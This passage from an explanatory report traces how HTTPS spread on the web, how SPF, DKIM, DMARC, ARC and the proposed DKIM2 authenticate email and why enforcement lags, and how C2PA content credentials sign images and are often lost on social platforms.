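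These are correlations, and people who choose Cloudflare may already care more about security. But the researchers tested other explanations and found little support for them. Newer sites were not much more likely to use HTTPS than older ones, so the problem was not going to disappear as old sites closed. Running server software that Let's Encrypt's own installation program could configure also made almost no difference. Adoption seems to have depended less on tools that helped willing administrators than on hosts that set up HTTPS without being asked. The researchers estimated that adoption among less popular sites would have risen to 69% if the 20 largest hosts of such sites had moved all their customers to HTTPS.

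Automatic provision explains only part of Let's Encrypt's growth. Aas and colleagues found that the largest hosts that obtained certificates for all their customers accounted for 34% of the names it covered in 2019. Many other sites used hosting control panels with Let's Encrypt built in, or their administrators set it up themselves.

### Search rankings, browser features and warning labels

Google began to use HTTPS in its search rankings in August 2014, more than a year before Let's Encrypt opened, and described it as "a very lightweight signal". Site owners who depend on search traffic may have reacted more strongly than the signal warranted, but there is little evidence that HTTPS noticeably improved a site's ranking. To reassure owners who feared losing traffic, Google's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (2016) quoted the retailer Wayfair and the news site CNET, which both reported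 no meaningful change in their rankings after switching. Their experience also suggests that there was not much to gain.

Browser makers offered a more tangible reward by limiting new features to secure pages. Service workers, which let a site work offline, required HTTPS, and so did notifications sent to a visitor's device. Some existing features came to require it too. In April 2016, for instance, Chrome stopped giving a visitor's location to pages that used plain HTTP. The major browsers also supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol published in 2015, only over encrypted connections. This bundling gave developers who wanted a faster site or a working map a reason to adopt HTTPS that was unrelated to eavesdropping. The restrictions probably mattered most to large, complex sites, since a simple blog needs few of these features.

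Large sites also depended on their suppliers. Browsers block unencrypted scripts on an encrypted page, so a newspaper that switched before its advertising networks did could lose advertising income. By November 2016 every advertisement that came through Google's systems supported HTTPS. The *Washington Post* said the change had made no material difference to its revenue from Google's advertising exchange. Publishers still had to deal separately with the advertisements they sold directly.

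In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn users about entering passwords or card numbers on HTTP pages, and by 2019 these and other browsers had begun to mark HTTP pages more generally. Previously, browsers had marked secure sites with a green lock and left others unmarked, and some users took the lock as a sign that the site itself was honest. Aas and colleagues note that browsers could switch to warnings only because HTTPS had become widespread, since users soon ignore a warning that appears on most pages.

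### Which change did the work?

In 2017, Felt and colleagues gave different explanations for the growth of HTTPS on large and small sites. Among 100 of the most popular sites outside Google, the share using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017, which they attributed to public demand and to features that required HTTPS. Among the million sites they surveyed, the share that supported HTTPS at all rose from 30% to 40% in ten months, which they attributed to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace. These explanations are informed judgements that the team did not test. The team came from Google, Mozilla and Cisco, and one member, Richard Barnes, had helped to build Let's Encrypt.

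Most sites that used Let's Encrypt were new to HTTPS, and Aas and colleagues conclude that it "has been responsible for significant growth in HTTPS deployment". But in their data, it had a much smaller role in everyday browsing. In 2019 its certificates secured only 3.6% of the full handshakes (the exchanges that set up encrypted connections) made by users of Firefox's test version. The most popular sites mostly bought certificates from other authorities. Of about 94,000 sites that stayed among the top million from 2015 to 2019 and were using Let's Encrypt by the end, three-quarters had already used HTTPS with a different authority.

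The timing also makes it unlikely that free certificates caused most of the early growth in encrypted page loads. Gmail had made HTTPS its default in 2010, and Twitter promoted it to users in 2012. The $178 price of a certificate did not hold back companies of that size. Aertsen estimated that by summer 2016 Let's Encrypt covered at least 2% of known domains, a small share despite rapid growth in its first year. Yet by that November, Chrome's desktop users were already loading more than half of their pages over HTTPS. Large sites had more resources and faced more public pressure, especially after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance.

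Most likely, decisions by large sites produced much of the early rise in HTTPS page loads, while free certificates, mostly installed by hosting companies, brought in the much larger number of small sites. The 3.6% figure may understate the influence of Let's Encrypt, because its competition could have encouraged other certificate authorities and hosting companies to give certificates away. It is hard to tell how many would have done so anyway.

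Nobody can measure each change's contribution separately, because the changes overlapped between 2014 and 2019, often affected the same sites, and were never tested by withholding one from a comparable group. They probably also strengthened one another. A small business, for example, is more likely to respond to a warning label if its host can fix the problem for free. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list free certificates, browser features, search rankings and HSTS, and credit "whatever combination" made the difference.

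### Costs fell before penalties tightened

The order of events is easier to establish than the size of each effect. The strictest measures came last, when few sites were left to affect.

| Date | Change | HTTPS use at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search ranking slightly favours HTTPS | Under 30% of Firefox page loads |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt offers free, automatic certificates to the public | 30–45% of Chrome page loads |
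| April 2016 | WordPress.com announces HTTPS for all its sites; Chrome stops sharing location with HTTP pages | Over half of Chrome's desktop page loads by November |
| Early 2017 | Chrome and Firefox warn about passwords and card numbers on HTTP pages | A majority of desktop page loads, but under half on Android by some measures |
| October 2026 | Chrome asks all users before opening a public HTTP site | About 97–99% of Chrome page loads from public sites in 2025 |

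The card companies' mandate came long before certificates were cheap, and Google adjusted its rankings before certificates were free. But the mandate applied only to merchants, who had an obvious reason to protect payments, and the ranking change was slight. No browser maker put a serious obstacle in front of every HTTP site while a typical certificate still cost $178 a year.

A browser that showed a warning before loading HTTP pages in 2015 would have interrupted its users on more than half of the pages they opened. Many would have learned to click past the warning or moved to another browser. Site owners would have had a better excuse for not switching, since HTTPS was still expensive and easy to set up incorrectly. As HTTPS spread, each new restriction affected fewer page loads, and the remaining owners could comply more cheaply. Felt and colleagues predicted in 2017 that the last large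 sites would "feel pressured to meet the changing industry standard".

No authority planned this sequence from the start. Google contributed to several of the changes through its search engine, advertising business and browser, but it did not control Let's Encrypt or most of the hosts. The sequence therefore supports the idea that cheap compliance makes enforcement practical, but it does not prove that penalties would always fail if they came first.

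### The last few per cent

By 2025 much of the remaining HTTP traffic went to private addresses rather than to the public web. Examples include the settings page of a home router at 192.168.0.1 and a company's internal site. Certificate authorities cannot issue ordinary certificates for these addresses because nobody owns them. Millions of devices use 192.168.0.1, each on its own network. In January 2025, 5.5% of page loads in Firefox were of pages at private addresses, and 2.4% were of other unencrypted pages.

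Private addresses also explain most of the differences between operating systems. When Thompson and colleagues left them out, the HTTPS share of page loads in Chrome rose from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows, and was over 99% on Android and Mac. Linux users probably include more developers and system administrators, who often work with machines on their own networks. An attacker must already be on the local network to exploit an unencrypted private page, so the risk is usually lower than on a public site.

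Users don't notice another kind of HTTP traffic. Many old links still begin with "http", and the site redirects the visitor to a secure page before the browser can show a "Not secure" label. An attacker needs only that one unencrypted request to send the visitor somewhere else. Thompson and colleagues contacted some of the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and found that many could switch to HTTPS without unusual difficulty but had never considered it.

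Browser makers disagreed about how strictly to handle these cases. Firefox developed a mode that tries HTTPS first and silently returns to HTTP if that fails. This avoids interrupting the user, but an attacker who blocks the secure connection can still force an insecure one. A stricter mode asks for permission before using HTTP. Only about two million users ever turned it on, and about a third of them later turned it off. Kerschbaumer and colleagues concluded that most people want protection by default but dislike warnings. They also opposed blocking HTTP completely, since that would make many old sites unreachable. They suggested that browsers might one day block only newly created HTTP sites.

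Chrome had offered its own version of the strict mode, "Always Use Secure Connections", as an option since 2022. To make it tolerable as a default, Google limited it to public sites and stopped it from repeatedly warning people about sites they visited regularly. Google then switched it on for a small percentage of users in 2025. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. The trial showed that the warnings would be rare, but the published results do not include how many people turned back when they saw one, so they are weaker evidence that the warnings prevent harm.

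Google planned to extend the setting in two stages, first to more than a billion users who had chosen stronger protection against dangerous sites, and then to everyone. It announced the second stage on 21 October 2026. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the older label was easy to overlook and appeared only after the browser had made the insecure connection. Chrome now asks users before it makes one. They can still continue to the site or turn the setting off. The default doesn't apply to private addresses, so a home router's settings page still opens over HTTP without a warning.

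## Email authentication, widely published but often not enforced

A browser can refuse an unencrypted page without knowing anything about the company behind it, but a mail service can't reliably refuse forged messages unless it knows which servers may send mail in a company's name. Many companies do not have a complete list themselves. SPF and DKIM let a mail service check where a message came from, and DMARC compares the results with the sender's address that the reader sees. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found that 458,467 of the million most popular domains had a DMARC record in July 2026. Only 46.9% of those records requested action on every message that failed the check.

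### One genuine invoice and one forgery

Every email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the "envelope" address during delivery and return failure notices to it. Readers normally see only the From address, which the original email system lets senders set to anything. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues) notes that this freedom has honest uses, such as forwarding, as well as dishonest ones.

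Suppose the accounts department at example.com emails an invoice to a customer. A forger sends the same customer a fake invoice, also with accounts@example.com in the From line. For the envelope address, the forger uses attacker.example, a domain the forger owns.

SPF checks the domain in the envelope address. The customer's mail service looks up that domain's SPF record to see whether it lists the server delivering the message. The genuine invoice passes because example.com lists its own mail server. The forged invoice also passes, because the forger has published a record for attacker.example that lists the forger's server.

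With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender's server digitally signs the body and some of the headers, including the From line, and names the domain whose key it used. The receiving service fetches the public key from that domain's DNS records and checks the signature. Both invoices pass again, one with a key from example.com and the other with a key from attacker.example.

DMARC adds the missing comparison with the From line. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version of the standard. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line. By default, a subdomain such as mail.example.com also matches example.com.

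| Check | Genuine invoice | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Domain in the From line | example.com | example.com |
| SPF | Passes for example.com | Passes for attacker.example |
| DKIM | Passes for example.com | Passes for attacker.example |
| Does either match the From line? | Yes, both | No |
| DMARC result | Pass | Fail |

A DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the message. A forger can pass every check by registering examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, or by putting a trusted company's name beside an unrelated address. Such tricks may account for some of the phishing messages that passed DMARC in the study described earlier.

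### None, quarantine and reject

The owner of example.com can tell receivers how to treat failures by publishing a DNS record at _dmarc.example.com:

`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@example.com`

The `v` tag identifies the record as DMARC, `p` gives the owner's policy and `rua` gives an address for reports. Mail services that support reporting send a summary to this address, usually once a day, showing which servers sent mail using the domain and whether their messages passed.

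| Setting | The owner's position on mail that fails | Usual result if the receiver follows it |
|---|---|---|
| `p=none` | No preference | The message arrives as it would have without the record |
| `p=quarantine` | The message is suspicious | It goes to the spam folder |
| `p=reject` | The failure clearly shows misuse of the domain | The receiving server refuses it |

Many people call `p=none` monitoring mode. Herr and Levine reserve the term for domain owners who also receive reports and use them to fix problems. An owner who publishes `p=none` without a reporting address is not monitoring anything, and forged invoices can still reach customers.

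Small details can also undo a strict policy. An owner can set `p=reject` for the main domain but exempt its subdomains, which lets a forger send email from an invented address such as accounts@billing.example.com. Länge and colleagues found errors in about 1% of the DMARC records they collected in April 2025, including commas in place of semicolons and misspelled policies such as "non" and "quarantinei".

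### How honest intermediaries fail the checks

Many universities give graduates permanent addresses and forward the mail to their current mailboxes. If the customer gave example.com such an address, the genuine invoice reaches the final mail service from the university's server. That server is not in example.com's SPF record, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature usually survives if the university doesn't change the message. The IETF therefore requires domains with `p=reject` to sign their mail with DKIM and not rely on SPF alone.

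Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often change the message. A typical list adds its name to the subject line and a footer to the body, then sends the result to every subscriber. These changes break the author's DKIM signature. SPF may pass, but only for the list's domain, which does not match the domain of the author's address in the From line. DMARC therefore fails, as it does for the forged invoice.

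If the author's domain has `p=reject`, a subscriber's mail service may refuse the message. Many list programs treat refusals as a sign that the subscriber's address no longer works, and cancel the subscription. A subscriber can therefore be removed from a list because someone else posted from a domain with a strict policy.

A company's own mail can also fail DMARC. Outside firms may send its newsletters, payslips or support tickets with the company's address in the From line, and these messages fail until someone sets up matching SPF or DKIM for each firm. The company may not know about all of these firms, since a local office can sign up for such a service without telling the people who manage the domain.

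### ADSP, Yahoo and the rewritten From line

ADSP (Author Domain Signing Practices), which the IETF published in 2009, was an early attempt at the kind of declaration that Ozment and Schechter recommended. It let domain owners declare that they signed all their mail with DKIM and, if they chose, ask receivers to discard anything without a valid signature from their domain.

ADSP could block genuine mail even from senders who signed every message. It recognised only DKIM, so a mailing list could make a genuine message look forged by adding a footer, and the resulting refusals could get other subscribers removed from the list. Domain owners also received no reports to warn them of these problems in advance. Few domains used ADSP, and the IETF retired it in 2013. DMARC kept the public declaration but accepted SPF as an alternative to DKIM and added reporting.

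These improvements did not help mailing lists, whose messages usually fail both routes. The problem became serious in April 2014, when Yahoo set `p=reject` for yahoo.com. The policy suited a domain that forgers often abused, but people also used yahoo.com addresses to write to mailing lists. Other mail services that followed Yahoo's policy began rejecting those messages.

List operators adapted by putting their own address in the From line. According to the IETF, some programs use the list's address for every message, while others turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The message then passes DMARC for the list's domain and reaches readers, but they no longer see the author's ordinary address, and passing shows only that the message came through the list. All mailing list software now has some such workaround, and operators treat it as "a fact of life".

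Yahoo's policy therefore fails Thaler's test that every party should gain. Yahoo protected its domain, while list operators had to change their software just to restore the service they had before. They did so because too many of their members used Yahoo for them to ignore it. A gatekeeper can thus force others to adapt to a standard that gives them no benefit, but in this case the workaround gave up part of the information that DMARC was supposed to protect.

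### ARC and DKIM2

In 2019 the IETF published ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), an experimental protocol meant to avoid rewriting the From line. A forwarder or mailing list that supports ARC checks each message on arrival, records the results, and signs both the record and the message as forwarded. If the next service also supports ARC, it adds its own record. The final receiver can verify the chain and learn that the message passed DMARC before the list changed it.

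The receiver still has to decide whether to believe the list. A spammer can run a server that claims to be a forwarder and sign a false statement that a forged invoice passed authentication. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) gives this as the main reason for ending the experiment. To rely on ARC across the internet, a receiver would need to know the reputations of a vast and changing set of forwarders. Even early users mostly kept hand-made lists of the ones they trusted. ARC also did not record what a forwarder had changed, so a receiver could not tell a harmless footer from a new payment link.

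ARC worked better within a single organisation, which could use it to check for unexpected changes as mail moved between its own servers. Some members of the IETF's DMARC group think it did reasonably well elsewhere too. In early 2026 one of them, Seth, reported evidence that ARC was "strongly adopted" in some places. This does not necessarily contradict Adams and Levine, because a large company can deploy ARC by adding its records to all outgoing mail even if few receivers trust those records enough to accept a message that fails DMARC.

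DKIM2, the proposed successor to DKIM, would let receivers see for themselves how forwarders changed a message. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) describes a chain in which each system that forwards a message adds a signature. A mailing list that alters the message also attaches a "recipe" for undoing its changes. The recipe might restore the original subject line and keep only the first twenty lines of the body. The receiver follows it to rebuild the original message, then checks the author's signature. The receiver can also judge the list by what it added.

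DKIM2 could also attract large mailbox providers by helping them stop "replay" attacks. Under the present DKIM, a spammer who obtains one signed message can resend it to millions of people without breaking the signature. DKIM2 signatures also cover the addresses that the message travels between, so a receiver can detect a copy sent somewhere its sender did not intend. Bundling this protection with benefits for mailing lists might lead a provider that cares little about lists to adopt the standard. Mailing lists would benefit fully only once authors' mail services, list software and receivers all supported it.

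Deployment of DKIM2 is probably some years away. The specification, written by employees of Yahoo, Google and the mail company Fastmail, was still a working draft on 1 November 2026 and could still change. No mailbox provider had deployed it as of August 2026, according to PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained*.

### The 2026 standard and what receivers do

DMARC did not become a formal internet standard until long after it was in wide use. The 2015 version was only informational. On 20 May 2026 the IETF published a revised version in three parts on its Standards Track (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). The revision removes the `pct` tag, which let domain owners apply a policy to a percentage of failing messages, and adds a simpler test setting. It also lets owners set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist.

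The most contentious question was who should use `p=reject`. In IETF documents, "MUST NOT" is an absolute ban, while "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions for good reasons. In February 2024 Todd Herr, one of the new standard's two editors, noticed that the draft used both phrases for the same advice and asked colleagues about it in *DMARCbis WGLC Significant(ish) Issue*. The published text uses the weaker form, so domains whose users might post to mailing lists "SHOULD NOT" use `p=reject`. Owners who want it anyway should first spend at least a month at `p=none` and an equally long period at `p=quarantine`, then compare the results.

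Some participants thought the advice understated the problem. In *Discussion Thread for Issue 155*, Jim pointed out in October 2024 that a sender cannot control how recipients forward mail. His own alumni forwarder broke DKIM signatures, and by that reasoning `p=reject` would be safe only within a closed group of domains. He is right about the risk to individual messages, but a bank may reasonably accept some lost mail in exchange for fewer forgeries. An owner who uses a domain only for automatic receipts risks less than a university whose staff write to mailing lists every day.

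Under the new standard, receivers also must not reject a message solely because the sender's domain has `p=reject`. They must consider other evidence, such as the sender's usual patterns, and if they have none, they must treat the message as if the policy were `p=quarantine`. According to EasyDMARC's *Forget DMARCbis. It’s just DMARC Now*, Herr interprets this rule to mean that the policy has always been a request and the receiver makes the decision.

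Published records therefore cannot show whether receivers enforce a policy, and the best evidence that they do is the damage enforcement causes. The IETF acknowledges that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that messages from mailing lists often bounce because of `p=reject`, and adds that it is "unlikely that any advice in this document will change that". This suggests that many receivers follow strict policies too literally, but the IETF does not give a rate. Receivers that override a policy should say so in their reports to the domain's owner, so that owners have some idea of how their policies work in practice.

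### A mandate to reject and a mandate to publish

The US government and the large mailbox providers both made DMARC compulsory for certain senders, but with different requirements. The Department of Homeland Security's Binding Operational Directive 18-01, issued in October 2017, gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to publish at least `p=none` with an address for reports, and a year to reach `p=reject`. The directive's stated reason, quoted by Meysam Azad of the monitoring company DMARCguard, was that a reject policy "provides the strongest protection against spoofed email".

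Google and Yahoo announced their rules in October 2023 and introduced them during 2024. Länge and colleagues report that the rules applied to anyone who sent either provider at least 5,000 emails a day, and that Microsoft joined in May 2025. Senders have to use both SPF and DKIM and publish a valid DMARC record, or their mail may go to spam or bounce. But all three providers accept `p=none`. Azad quotes Google's guidelines, under which a sender's policy "can be set to none". The providers recommend a reporting address but do not require one.

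| | US directive (2017) | Mailbox providers' rules (2024–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Civilian federal agencies | High-volume senders to Google, Yahoo or Microsoft |
| Minimum DMARC policy | `p=none` after 90 days, `p=reject` after a year | `p=none`, with no date for a stricter policy |
| Address for reports | Required | Recommended |
| Cost of refusing | Breach of a binding government order | Mail may go to spam or bounce |

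A mailbox provider had good reasons to require less than `p=reject`. If Google refused mail from every large sender without that setting, it would penalise organisations that followed the IETF's advice to avoid it, and its own users would lose mail they wanted. A government can order its agencies to accept such disruption, and an agency can tell its staff not to post to mailing lists from their work addresses.

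The providers also got much of what they needed without a strict policy. SPF and DKIM let a provider tie a newsletter to the domain that sent it and judge that domain by how recipients react, which works just as well at `p=none`. A strict policy mainly helps the domain's owner and the people a forger might deceive, including users of other mail services. The rules therefore had a purpose beyond getting owners to publish records, which surveys of DMARC policies cannot measure.

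The rules were, however, a weak way to make domain owners ask for protection. A company could meet the DMARC requirement by copying one line into its DNS records. In July 2026 the most common record in Berezin's data was that line, `v=DMARC1; p=none;`, on 58,064 domains. Another 32,682 had the same line without the final semicolon. Together these are about a fifth of all domains with a DMARC record. Neither version of the line includes an address for receiving reports, so the domains' owners cannot learn from DMARC whether a stricter policy would be safe. Rules that require only publication, as several AI laws do, encourage this kind of nominal compliance.

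Adoption figures are consistent with a strong effect on publishing. Berezin finds a clear jump in the number of records after the 2024 rules. In EasyDMARC's (2026) survey of 1.8 million popular domains, the share with a record rose from 47.7% in 2025 to 52.1% in 2026. Microsoft's rule seems to have added little, perhaps because most large senders had already published a record for Google and Yahoo. Länge and colleagues scanned 100,000 popular domains daily from April to December 2025 and saw a steady rise with no jump.

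The effect of the government directive is harder to measure. Azad found DMARC records on 76.4% of .gov domains, compared with 30.4% of all domains in the same scan, and takes this as evidence that mandates and well-managed IT departments make a difference. But the .gov figure includes state and local bodies, which the directive does not cover, and counts records with any policy, so it does not measure compliance. The directive does not cover universities and colleges either, yet 84.0% of .edu domains had records. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of a mandate from that of a well-managed IT department.

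### Why the counts differ

Several companies publish counts of DMARC records, and the results vary widely.

| Survey | Date | Domains scanned | With a DMARC record | Quarantine or reject, among those with a record | Quarantine or reject, among all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard | August 2026 | 99,300 | 58.1% | 64.0% | about 37% |
| Berezin | July 2026 | 1 million | about 46% | 46.9% | about 22% |
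| EasyDMARC | March 2026 | 1.8 million | 52.1% | about 44% | about 23% |
| Azad | February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | about 42% | 12.8% |
| Länge and colleagues | April 2025 | 100,000 | 55.0% | about 47% | about 26% |

Measured DMARC adoption depends heavily on which domains a survey covers. Owners of popular domains are more likely to have security staff and a brand to protect, so adoption tends to fall as surveys include less popular domains. EasyDMARC found that 95% of the 500 largest US companies had a DMARC record and over 80% had a strict policy. Azad cites a survey of 73.3 million domains in which only 14.9% had records. Popularity does not explain every difference, since EasyDMARC's larger sample has a higher share with records than Berezin's. The two surveys used different lists of popular sites, and such lists may include many domains that nobody uses for email.

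The surveys also define a strict policy differently. Berezin counts a domain only if its policy covers 100% of failing messages. Länge and colleagues also exclude domains that leave their subdomains at `p=none`. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* counts owners who ask receivers to quarantine or reject failing messages. These differences and the sixteen months between the two scans may explain part of the gap between 47% and 64% in samples of similar size, but the published results don't show how much.

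Removing the `pct` tag will complicate later comparisons. Suppose a domain owner has published `p=quarantine; pct=50`. A receiver that follows the old standard treats about half of the failing messages as suspicious, and Berezin does not count the domain. A receiver that follows the new standard ignores the percentage and treats all of them as suspicious, although the record has not changed.

All four counts from 2026 come from people who work for email companies, most of which sell help with DMARC and so have an interest in showing that many domains still need protection. The academic survey by Länge and colleagues gives some reassurance, because its results are in the same range. The evidence suggests that roughly half of popular domains have a DMARC record and roughly half of those have a strict policy, but it does not support much more precise estimates.

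DMARC enforcement seems to be increasing over the longer term, though the recent trend is unclear. Länge and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which almost three-quarters of DMARC records used `p=none`, compared with a little over half in the recent surveys of large samples. In their own sample, the share of all domains that had a full rejection policy and also received reports rose from 13.1% to 14.8% in eight months. Berezin, however, describes a plateau, and the share of DMARC domains with a full strict policy fell by 0.44 percentage points in the month before the July scan. That fall covers only one month and could be the result of new adopters starting at `p=none`.

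### Monitoring as a first stage

The strongest argument for `p=none` is that owners need it to find their own mistakes. Even a careful owner can overlook a server or an agreement with an outside sender, and the IETF advises starting at `p=none` so that reports can reveal these omissions. This may take many months, depending on how often the organisation sends mail. Some messages, such as tax documents, go out only once a year, and an owner who moved to `p=reject` too soon might not discover the problem until those messages bounced.

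Receivers send the reports in a format intended for software, so a domain owner has to install a program or pay a service to read them. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for fewer than ten family domains, wrote in a comment on Berezin's article about considering a move to `p=quarantine`. Kamath had no time to process the reports and feared that the change would worsen existing delivery problems. For a small operator, a stricter policy can carry a visible risk of lost mail and bring little visible benefit.

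SPF also limits a record to ten further DNS lookups, which organisations with many outside senders can exceed because each sender can use up several. Azad found that 4.8% of domains with SPF exceeded the limit. The SPF check then returns an error, so an owner who moved to `p=reject` could lose genuine mail from any sender that had not set up DKIM.

Some domain owners retreat after adopting a strict policy too quickly. In the daily scans by Länge and colleagues, 159 domains with no DMARC record went straight to full rejection with reports, then removed the record. Another 185 did the same with a quarantine-level policy. The researchers suspect the strict policies were blocking genuine mail, but they did not ask the owners.

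In the same scans, `p=none` was more often followed by enforcement when the domain also had an address for reports. Of the 19,625 domains that started with a reporting address but no effective protection, about 10% moved to quarantine or reject over the eight months, counting the most common routes. Only about 3% of the 8,508 domains with neither protection nor reports did the same. The address itself may not cause the difference, since owners who ask for reports are probably more committed already. Still, a `p=none` record without a reporting address is weak evidence that its owner is preparing to enforce anything.

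Even when owners receive reports, progress is slow. If 10% of the domains still in monitoring mode moved to a stricter policy every eight months and none went back, it would take more than four years for half of them to move. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which Azad quotes, found that most organisations can move on after about six to eight weeks. Some owners have good reasons to stay in monitoring mode, since the IETF advises against `p=reject` for organisations whose staff use mailing lists, but that advice does not explain why so many owners never ask for reports.

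Hosting companies solved a similar problem for HTTPS by switching it on for all their customers, but mail providers cannot easily do this for DMARC. A web host can install a certificate without knowing anything about a customer's business. Microsoft or Google may run a company's mailboxes without knowing which outside firms send its newsletters and invoices, so a policy the provider chose on its own could block those messages. Chenard found that 89.4% of domains using Microsoft 365 had a DMARC record, after adjusting for popularity, but only 68.3% of those had a strict policy. For Google Workspace the figures were 80.6% and 62.1%. Customers of both providers were therefore much more likely than average to publish a record, but the share of their records with a strict policy was close to the whole sample's 64.0%.

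The providers could still ask for more without requiring `p=reject` from everyone. They have the leverage, since Google and Microsoft receive the mail for 38.6% of the popular domains that accept email, according to Berezin. Requiring a working address for reports would not block any genuine messages, and would give domain owners the information they need for the next step. A deadline for `p=quarantine` would be riskier, because forwarded messages and mailing list posts would end up in spam folders more often. Until receivers can recognise legitimate changes to a message, which DKIM2 is meant to make possible, some of the harm from a stricter mandate would still fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

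## Content credentials, signed at the source and lost on the way

Mailing lists break DKIM signatures partly because they have no standard way to record what they changed. Content credentials give editing programs a standard way to record changes. A program can crop a photograph, describe the crop in a new signed record and keep the old record beside it. But few of these records reach readers. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes posting an AI-generated video, with its credential intact, to eight large social platforms, all of which removed the credential. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the largest social platforms, all sit on C2PA's steering committee.

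### Inside a credential

When an agency photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard, the camera creates a manifest, the technical name for a single content credential. The manifest contains assertions, which are separate statements about the file, such as when the camera captured it and whether AI had any part in it. One assertion holds a hash of the picture, which ties the manifest to that file. The camera then hashes the assertions, lists these hashes in a "claim" and signs the claim with its private key.

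Changing a pixel breaks the match with the picture's hash. Changing the capture time breaks the match between that assertion and the claim, and changing the claim invalidates the signature. C2PA calls this "tamper-evident" because it can reveal a change but not prevent one. It cannot reveal changes to the excluded parts of the file described earlier.

The agency's picture editor then brightens the photograph. If the editing program supports the standard, it writes a second manifest with a hash of the brightened version and stores the camera's manifest inside that manifest as the history of an "ingredient". A collage of three photographs would have three ingredients, each with its own history.

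A reader's software cannot fully recheck an ingredient, because the file no longer contains the original pixels. The editing program therefore checks the camera's manifest when it opens the picture and records the result, and everyone later relies on that record. Something similar happens when a person crops a picture in a program that ignores credentials and then opens it in one that supports them. The second program signs the cropped picture, which implicitly endorses a change made outside that program.

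At the end of the chain, a validator reads the manifests and reports what it found. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists three results:

- "Valid" means that the credential is intact and matches the file, but the signer may not be on C2PA's trust list.
- "Trusted" means that the credential is intact and the signer is on the list.
- "No Content Credentials found" means that nobody created a credential or that someone removed it.

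The difference between "valid" and "trusted" matters because anyone can make their own certificate and use it to sign an invented history. Even a "trusted" result does not show that a picture is truthful, since a photographer can stage a scene in front of an approved camera.

Certificates also expire. A trusted time-stamp signed by an independent authority can show that the camera used its certificate while the certificate was still valid, and C2PA keeps a second trust list for these authorities. Of the 15 images with credentials in IPTC's July 2026 crawl, 13 passed every check, including whether the signer was on IPTC's own list. One had an expired certificate, and one was the recompressed image mentioned earlier.

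### The consortium, the campaign and the trust list

C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative are separate groups, though people often confuse them. C2PA writes the specification and decides which certificate issuers go on the trust list. According to C2PA (2022), Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded it in February 2021, and the Initiative was a separate partner that contributed to the specification. The Initiative, which Adobe started in 2019, promotes content credentials and publishes free software for reading and writing them. Joining it does not put a company's products on C2PA's list.

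C2PA opened a conformance programme on 4 June 2025. The maker of a camera, editing program or AI generator submits the product to be evaluated for security and compliance with the specification. If it passes, C2PA lists it publicly, and the maker can get signing certificates from an approved issuer. A company doesn't have to join C2PA or pay to use the specification, but C2PA's *FAQs* say that issuers set their own fees for certificates.

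The programme has two security levels. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one, which requires secure hardware. The certificate includes the level, so a website could in principle treat a picture from a secure phone differently from one signed by ordinary software.

By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed assessment, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Three months earlier, C2PA had written that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of content credentials. A company can use the standard without having its product assessed, and only the count of assessed products involves an outside check. C2PA warns buyers that products outside the assessment programme may not work with one another.

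Pictures signed before the programme opened use certificates from an older, interim trust list, which validators may ignore. A photographer who signed early could therefore have records that newer software does not trust.

Nikon's experience in 2025 shows why C2PA wanted stricter checks. The company added credentials to its Z6III camera that summer. In September a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine an unsigned picture from the memory card with a new exposure and sign the result as if the camera had captured it all. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. The trust system let Nikon respond, but crudely, because the revocation also affected owners who had never misused their cameras.

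### Cameras, phones and AI generators

Professional cameras were the first products to sign photographs, and video followed. Sony's PXW-Z300, released in 2025, was the first camcorder to support the standard, according to a Japanese column on a provenance conference in Tokyo that October (小寺, 2026, *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*). Phones can reach far more people. Google (2025) added signing to the Pixel 10's camera app and to Google Photos, so one company's software covers both capture and editing.

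AI companies can add credentials more easily than camera makers because they generate the files on their own servers and do not need a secure chip in each customer's device. OpenAI and Google both attach C2PA manifests that mark their images as AI-generated. Meta's image generator instead writes this information into the file's ordinary, unsigned metadata. Coverage can be incomplete even within one company. In October 2025, OpenAI added credentials to videos from its Sora app but not to those from the version it offered to software developers.

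OpenAI was the most common signer in IPTC's July crawl, accounting for six of the 15 signed images. The standard was originally meant to help publishers prove that their pictures were genuine, but on news sites it was at least as likely to identify an AI-generated picture.

### Apple's separate system

The iPhone is the largest gap among signers. *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (gen-ai.news, 2026) points out that iPhones take an enormous share of the world's photographs and that built-in signing would require no effort from their owners. But by October 2026, Apple had chosen to build its own system, Reference Image, instead of adding C2PA credentials to every photograph.

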